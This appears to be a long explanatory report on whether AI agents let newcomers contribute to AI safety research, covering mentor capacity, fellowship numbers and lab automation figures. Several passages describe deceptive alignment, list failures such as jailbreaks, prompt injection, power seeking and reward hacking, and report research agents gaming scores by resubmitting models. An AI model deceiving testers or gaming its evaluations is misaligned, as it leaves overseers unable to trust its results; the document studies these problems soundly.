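If an expert spends an eight-hour day building an environment and 50 people use it, the expert has spent about ten minutes per user. But users can only study questions that the builder foresaw, and a mistake in the environment would affect all 50 projects. A high score may also mean little, since an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's internal activity well using few features, none of which a person can interpret. There is no known study of whether outsiders with such an environment produce research that experts consider useful.

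### What employers said in late 2025

John Teichman was less hopeful in a report for MATS. He interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in the last quarter of 2025, and found that technical research was most short of senior people who could supervise others.

Many talented junior researchers want to enter the field, but a senior researcher can mentor only a few well. More money does not solve this quickly, because an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its senior staff. Employers therefore look for people who need little guidance from the start. A few larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

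Employers with so little time to supervise want strong evidence about each candidate. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, more than qualifications, interviews or publications. Agents may strengthen this preference if, as Raffel suspects, some applicants' drafts are written almost entirely by a language model.

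The interviewees also thought that senior engineers used agents much more effectively than juniors. An experienced engineer notices bad program design and tells the agent how to improve it, while a junior often accepts code that somebody later has to rewrite. Teichman concludes that automation may raise the standard people must meet instead of lowering it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and skill at directing AI systems.

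This comparison applies best to large programs that many people maintain. Bad design matters less in a newcomer's script for a single experiment, but a silent error matters just as much. The advantage of long experience may be smaller than employers think. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, only novices fell well behind. If research follows the same pattern, newcomers may need a solid grounding in machine learning rather than ten years of experience.

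Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose whom to interview, and as a training programme it benefits when employers value mentored experience. The interviews took place just as agents were becoming reliable, so some opinions may already be out of date. Employers were also mostly describing whom they would hire, and a person could publish a useful set of test questions without being someone an organisation would pay and supervise for years.

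### How the barrier can fall while the bar rises

MATS sorts safety researchers into three types, based on interviews with 31 senior people in the field. Iterators run experiments within an existing research agenda. Connectors create new agendas, often by turning a theoretical argument into something researchers can test. Amplifiers manage and support other researchers. Most people in the field are Iterators, and Kidd says they are still the type most organisations want to hire.

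The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, summarises part of Kidd's account by saying that agents are beginning to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Kidd himself predicted that tools such as Claude Code would "erode away the minimum technical skills required to contribute". This should affect Iterators most, because they do most of the coding. Kidd's conclusion was similar to Teichman's. He expects management and other people skills to become scarcer as agents take over technical work, and he warned that Iterators who learn to manage neither people nor AI systems could be left behind.

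Both men can be right, because being able to do a task is different from being chosen to do it. Suppose an experiment used to require a programming score of 60 out of 100 and now requires only 30. Many more people can run it, but if the number of paid positions stays the same, more people compete for each one, and employers can also select for research judgement. Someone with a programming score of 70 and little research judgement might have got a position before but not now.

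MATS's admissions data give this some support. In an unsigned analysis, MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in across three cohorts, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Coding ability could still matter, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom had probably done well on the test. A test can identify people who lack a necessary skill even if it can't rank those who have it. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight.

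Other information from the applications did not predict success much better. In total, it accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Programmes therefore probably reject some people who would have done well.

Selection methods are changing. In January 2026, Kidd still advised applicants to some parts of MATS to practise coding without AI. But Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who studies how models work internally, asked his applicants to spend about ten hours investigating something interesting and let them use AI. A weak programmer with good research taste has a better chance under Nanda's method.

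### How many people are trying to enter

Newcomers usually enter the field through a fellowship, in which they do research with a mentor for a few months. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, and that many of these programmes accept less than 3% of applicants. These are one person's estimates, and the acceptance rates come from unpublished data. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a similar estimate of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, plus about 300 fellows in other kinds of safety work. That estimate comes from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field.

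MATS has a higher acceptance rate than many of these programmes. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers.

Acceptance rates at single programmes make entry look harder than it is, because people can apply to several. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five programmes would have a 14% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97⁵). The chances are not actually independent, because programmes look for similar strengths and the best applicants collect several offers. Some people can't take up a place because they cannot get a visa, live in the wrong place or lack the money, as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions.

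No reliable count of the whole field exists for 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025. Kidd cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Growth of 25% would add about 250 people to a field of 1,000, but at least 2,000 fellows are due to finish in 2026. Kidd says 80% of past MATS fellows found permanent work in AI safety. If the same share of 2,000 fellows did so, the field would gain 1,600 people and more than double in a year.

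Some of the gap must come from double counting, because people often complete more than one fellowship. The field may also be growing faster than the older estimate, or fellows from other programmes may find work less often. Zurek suspects the latter, especially after short or remote programmes. Definitions of a safety role also vary. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time safety roles, which would be almost the entire field by its own count for 2025.

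### What 200 mentors can supervise

More able applicants need not mean more researchers when mentors' time is limited. Suppose 200 mentors each have eight hours a week for supervision, and each person's project needs two. Each mentor can take four people, which makes 800 places. If agents raise the number of applicants capable of good work from 5,000 to 10,000, there are still only 800 places, so the share who get one falls from 16% to 8%.

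The programmes might end up with better people, but only if they can recognise them, which the MATS data suggest is difficult. To create more places, agents would have to save mentors' time. If each project needs h hours of supervision a week, the total number of places is

200 × 8/h

Halving h doubles the places to 1,600, the same gain as finding another 200 mentors.

| Effect of agents on supervision | Hours per project each week | People per mentor | Total places | Share of 5,000 applicants | Share of 10,000 applicants |
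|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 4 | 800 | 16% | 8% |
| Agents halve it | 1 | 8 | 1,600 | 32% | 16% |
| Agents replace half an hour of help with code | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,067 | 21% | 11% |
| Mentors spend half an hour more checking agents' work | 2.5 | 3.2 | 640 | 13% | 6% |

Whether more people can contribute depends on how mentors use their time. Agents can already answer questions about error messages and software installation, which should save mentors some time. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents are worse at judging whether a project is worth continuing, so a newcomer would still need a mentor for that. A newcomer with an agent may also bring a mentor ten results a week instead of two, any of which could contain a silent error.

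Four people per mentor is a high ratio for a training programme. MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 applicants that summer, and 63 of them went on a waiting list. Managers at large companies sometimes supervise many more people, and Kidd mentions one at Anthropic with 18 direct reports. But employees probably need less help than someone on a first project.

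The number of mentors can also grow. Kidd estimates that applications to become a MATS mentor are rising by about 50% a year. MATS has begun running three cohorts a year to expand its capacity. OpenAI scheduled a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, in which outside researchers work with its staff. Zurek argues that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so people who would never lead a research agenda could do some of the supervision.

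Agents could instead lead some mentors to take fewer people if, like Papailiopoulos in the post Willison quoted, they no longer need a student for quick first tests. If 50 of the 200 mentors stopped taking people for that reason, the original 800 places would fall to 600.

Zurek found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so mentoring time can't be the only limit. Some mentors may prefer to leave a place empty rather than spend months supervising someone who needs constant help. Programmes may also fail to recognise good applicants, particularly when reviewers have thousands of applications to read. If agents help more people reach the required standard, those people could fill some of the empty places without any new mentors.

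### Questions that experiments cannot settle

Making experiments easier to run helps most with questions that experiments can answer. Some safety research is conceptual, such as defining what it would mean for an AI system to be safe, or working out whether a safety method would still work on a much more capable model. This research usually produces an argument, a definition or a proof. Sceptics object that easier experiments will do little for it, because the field still lacks the ideas needed to decide which experiments to run.

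Deceptive alignment is an example of the problem. Kidd describes the worry that training could give a model a different goal from the one its developers intended. If the model were capable enough to detect that it was being trained, it might produce whatever answers the developers wanted. A safe model and a deceptive one would then behave the same way in tests.

Running more tests would not help if both kinds of model always passed. Suppose a researcher thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the safe model by the chance that a safe model would pass, divided by the chance that a deceptive one would. If both chances are 100%, the odds stay at 1 to 1 after a thousand tests. If someone invents a test that a deceptive model would fail 10% of the time, 20 passes raise the odds to

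(1/0.9)²⁰ = 8.2

or about 8 to 1 in favour of the safe model. This assumes that the tests are independent, so 20 versions of the same prompt would provide much less evidence. An agent can run all 20 in an afternoon. The hard part is inventing the first one and finding a reason to believe the 10%.

The objection is strong for questions like this, but experiments can still change what theorists believe. Kidd thinks language models turned out to understand human values in some important sense, contrary to earlier expectations. He is less sure what this implies, since a more capable model could still develop goals of its own.

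Agents might help conceptual researchers who can't program more than anyone else. A philosopher who has distinguished honesty from mere accuracy could ask an agent to build a test of that distinction, without first persuading an engineer to spend a month on it. This is close to what Connectors do. Most of the technical organisations in Teichman's interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

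But it is hard to get started this way. Kidd says organisations rarely hire people mainly for their ideas, and that people who are good at creating agendas tend to lead organisations already. At MATS, 36 of the 687 applicants who included theory in their chosen tracks received an offer (5.2%), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who included empirical research (6.4%). The groups overlap because many applicants chose more than one track.

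### Capabilities research and misuse

The same agents speed up capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. They may help it more than they help safety research, because capabilities researchers more often have a clear score for an agent to improve, such as training speed or accuracy on published tests.

This is a serious concern about agents in general, but a weaker argument against helping newcomers enter safety research. The companies that build the most powerful models already have agents, expert staff and enormous compute, so one more person with a single GPU adds little to their progress. The same person could add more to safety research, a small field where many questions have nobody working on them. Environments and datasets made for safety research should also help safety more than capabilities.

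Safety and capabilities research still overlap. A method for controlling a model's behaviour can make the model easier to sell, and someone who learns machine learning through a safety project may later take a capabilities job. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the AI safety field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential. There is no good measurement of whether the field's benefits outweigh its harms.

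Wider access also makes misuse easier. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents reduce the skill needed to weaken safeguards in biology models. An AI engineer without biology experience ran their test, though they rate the present risk from it as most likely low. Newcomers to safety research may not recognise when their data or results could help someone cause harm, which is another reason for an experienced person to review the work before publication.

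### What newcomers can usefully do now

It is hard to find well-documented safety results by newcomers who relied on agents and had no experienced supervisor. The owl study came out of a fellowship in 2025, before agents became reliable. It shows that a small experiment can reveal a lot, but it doesn't show what an unsupervised newcomer can do with an agent. In a few informal accounts, agents carried out most of a safety experiment in a day or two with a couple of hours of human attention, though at least one of the people involved then struggled to trust any of the output.

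The argument that more people can now make particular kinds of contribution to AI safety research is based mostly on what newcomers and AI agents have achieved in related work. It is strongest for replications, evaluations, datasets and tools.

A newcomer who replicates a study does not have to choose the question and has a published result to compare with. Agents are also good at rerunning a study when they have its original code. The blogger who tried to replicate emergent misalignment found a problem with the grading that other researchers could learn from, but claimed more than the experiment could support. A newcomer can avoid this mistake by reporting exactly what they ran and leaving the explanation open.

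Newcomers can also run an existing safety test on a new model. Developers release models and modified versions so often that many never get an independent test. A newcomer can first run the test on an older model and check that the score matches the published one, then change only the model. They should still read some of the replies, because a judge that worked well on older models may score a new model's replies incorrectly if their style is different.

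Building a dataset depends more on knowing a subject than on coding, so people from other fields may have an advantage. Fraser and colleagues tested their models only in English. A newcomer who speaks Swahili could translate the 440 unsafe requests, ask other speakers to check the translations and compare the automatic judge's grades with their own. A nurse could write medical questions that have plausible but dangerous answers. An agent can format and run the questions, but the nurse is a much better judge of which answers would hurt a patient.

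The evidence that more people can contribute is strongest for building tools, though most of it comes from software in general. Someone who builds a page showing each prompt, reply and grade side by side can see whether it works, and an experienced researcher can judge it in minutes. The page may still go unused, as many new apps seemed to in Demirer and colleagues' data, so it makes sense to ask researchers what they need first.

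The evidence is much weaker that unsupervised newcomers can propose new safety methods or explain why models behave as they do. These projects require fair baselines and judgement about whether the result matters, and agents did poorly on both in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Newcomers therefore need a mentor more for this kind of work.

Smaller contributions can also make better use of a mentor's time. Supervising a twelve-week project for two hours a week takes 24 hours. If an expert can review a finished dataset in three hours, they could review eight in the same time.

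## Will newcomers still be needed as agents take over more of the research?

Replicating a study and running an existing test on a new model are among the easiest safety research tasks for a newcomer working with an agent, and may also be among the easiest for an agent to do alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

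Rerunning a paper's code is a fixed procedure. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls automating such procedures "pipeline automation". People design the steps, such as a way of attacking a model with trick prompts, and agents carry them out. In "research automation", agents also come up with the ideas. The author thought many procedures were ready to be automated, but doubted that the models of the time could handle research automation.

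A lot of research lies in between, because people set the goal and the agent looks for a way to reach it. For example, an agent that has to improve a model's scores on four tests of deception needs to find a training method, but it does not need to ask whether the tests measure deception.

### Ten problems with ready-made tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents goals of this kind. They asked agents to reduce each of ten common failures in a free model with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

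| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
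| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Each failure had three to five public tests. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each one:

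(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model improves from 0.60 to 0.90 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. For results of 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If one test shows no improvement, the whole score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest test. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

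Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could train a model on one GPU for about 30 minutes per method, and they never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on an extra test the agents did not know about.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

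Anthropic, where much of the work took place, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for six human researchers. This comparison overstates the difference, because the 85% averages the best results from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the researchers reported the best, which inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high.

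Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets reached similar scores. The human ideas may therefore have been good starting points that only needed revision, although the agents were free to abandon them. But having experienced researchers choose the direction did not measurably improve the scores, and a newcomer who suggests a training method for a problem with good tests would probably add no more.

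The agents still depended on people in other ways. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. People also chose the ten failures and built the tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. The paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the current one, which covers only "well-characterized" failures.

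Agents are cheap for problems that do have tests. Chen and colleagues estimated that model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 before GPU time, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the share of their own research that agents do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or "collaborates", which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It does not work fully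 autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

It is hard to judge how much agents contribute to research from the share of the work they do, because choosing the question may take little of a project's time and still determine whether the rest is worth doing.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

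In its November update, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents. The rate also varied widely by type of work. The figures for technical questions and environments below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the update.

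| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The low figure for environments is encouraging for people who want to build tests, although OpenAI's environments are probably much more complicated than a newcomer's first dataset.

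Even with a fairly high success rate, an agent leaves people a lot to do in a longer project. Suppose a project needs five tasks of two to four hours, and the agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, independent of the others. It would complete all five without help only 2% of the time (0.46⁵). If its success rate on each task rose to 90%, it would complete all five 59% of the time. The need for human help could therefore fall quickly once agents become reliable on single tasks.

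### Newcomers as directors of agents

If agents run the experiments, newcomers could direct the agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". A newcomer with several agents might take on some of the directions that nobody else has time for.

Human attention already seems scarce at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. However, an agent that waits overnight costs very little, so the idle time does not prove that the company needs more people to direct agents.

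One safety researcher's estimates suggest that the benefit of agents depends on the experiment. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the researcher imagines many agents adjusting settings and analysing results while a person reviews a shortlist and suggests where to look next. The researcher first expected better tools for this kind of work to make it three to five times faster, but two months later lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. By then the team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to judge.

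Agents are easiest for newcomers to direct when experiments are quick and the scores are clear, but Chen and colleagues' agents did equally well without human direction under these conditions. Direction should matter more on slower and less clear-cut problems, but it also takes more judgement than most newcomers have.

To test whether newcomers direct agents well, researchers could give the same question and budget to agents working alone and to agents directed by a newcomer, then ask experts to grade the results without knowing which was which. If the newcomers' results were no better, there would be little reason for newcomers to direct agents except as training. No known study has made this comparison.

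### Judgement as the remaining qualification

A less hopeful view is that only people with strong judgement will keep a role. The two papers that experts rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' study support this, because the agents could do the engineering but could not tell which projects were worth pursuing. Employers interviewed by MATS also expect Connectors to become more valuable, which supports the same view.

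Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers think agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. But when OpenAI asked 28 researchers to choose between its latest internal model and a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, 27 chose the new model. A newcomer who mainly runs other people's experiments would have even more trouble competing.

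Hiring at Anthropic also seems to favour experience. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, juniors' share of the company's new technical staff fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and their share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Managers now emphasise autonomy and judgement over particular technical skills.

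The number of junior staff can grow even as their share falls. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's total headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If its technical staff grew at the same rate, then for every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, there were about 500 at the end, 70 of them junior. Other employers may not follow this pattern, because a famous and fast-growing company may find it unusually easy to attract experienced people.

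Strong judgement may not remain scarce either. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the person's choice. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is much easier than choosing a research question, but it is part of the same skill.

OpenAI's pre-training researchers said people came up with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

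Experience would stop protecting anyone's job if agents started choosing questions that experts rated as highly as those of senior researchers, or if people with modest training could regularly produce good research by directing agents. OpenAI's researchers can say where they think an idea came from, but they cannot show what would have happened without the person or the model.

### Checks from outside the laboratories

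Outside researchers may still be needed even if the laboratories' own agents become better at research than they are. A laboratory that sells a model has an interest in finding it safe, and outsiders have little information beyond what the laboratory provides. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

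METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed little risk from automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

Research by agents may need outside checks even more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Any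 kind of cheating that Claude doesn't recognise could have gone undetected.

But METR is an experienced organisation, so its success does not show that newcomers can do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. People without an established reputation are unlikely to get such access, so they would be limited to released models and published claims.

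Newcomers could still do useful checks. Chen and colleagues admit that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. A newcomer could train one of the small models with a published method and test whether it had become worse at, say, answering questions in Portuguese. The newcomer would have no stake in the result, but if Claude ran the test, they might miss the same problems as the laboratory.

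A laboratory could show how much such checks add by publishing the faults its own automated tests found in a model alongside those outsiders reported. If outsiders rarely found anything new, the main reason to involve more of them would be public trust. If they often did, the next question would be whether newcomers or experienced organisations had found the faults.

### Learning judgement without junior work

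Researchers have usually developed judgement by doing junior work. Someone who watches training runs, fixes broken experiments and repeats other people's results gradually learns which numbers to distrust. Agents are now good at much of this work. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance has declined and one team has stopped holding them. This saves time, but it gives less experienced people fewer chances to hear how colleagues diagnose a problem.

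The loss matters because people seem to learn to diagnose errors by fixing their own, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggested. If employers hire fewer juniors and agents fix the errors, fewer people will get that practice.

Newcomers might not be needed if agents acquire research judgement themselves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before a doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 would normally finish. But that is a company's target. If it slips and research groups have stopped training juniors, they cannot quickly make up the shortage of senior researchers, because training people takes years.

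Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others, since it can hire the people they train. The report on Anthropic's hiring acknowledges that the company's own measures, such as moving employees into other roles, do not directly solve the slowdown in junior hiring. It calls for government support for retraining and incomes.

At one law firm, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting once AI wrote some of the first drafts, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's interviews with 58 business customers. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct those drafts together. A mentor and a newcomer could review an agent's experiment in the same way, looking for a missing control or an unfair baseline. This would take more of the mentor's time, which is already in short supply.

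Research programmes have published little about changing their teaching in response. BlueDot advises trainees to let AI write the code in short projects, which changes what they practise, and Nanda's use of AI-assisted projects changes how he selects trainees. Neither change is evidence that people develop better judgement this way, and no known programme has compared its old and new teaching methods.

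Agents could also supply material for practice. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent describes and justifies its method before seeing any results. Trainees could read two of these descriptions, predict which method scored higher and explain why, then look up the answer. They could make 20 predictions in an afternoon, whereas a researcher running experiments by hand might wait months for that many results. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way of teaching. It might help trainees judge methods, but it would not teach them to choose a question, because the people who built the system had already set the goal.
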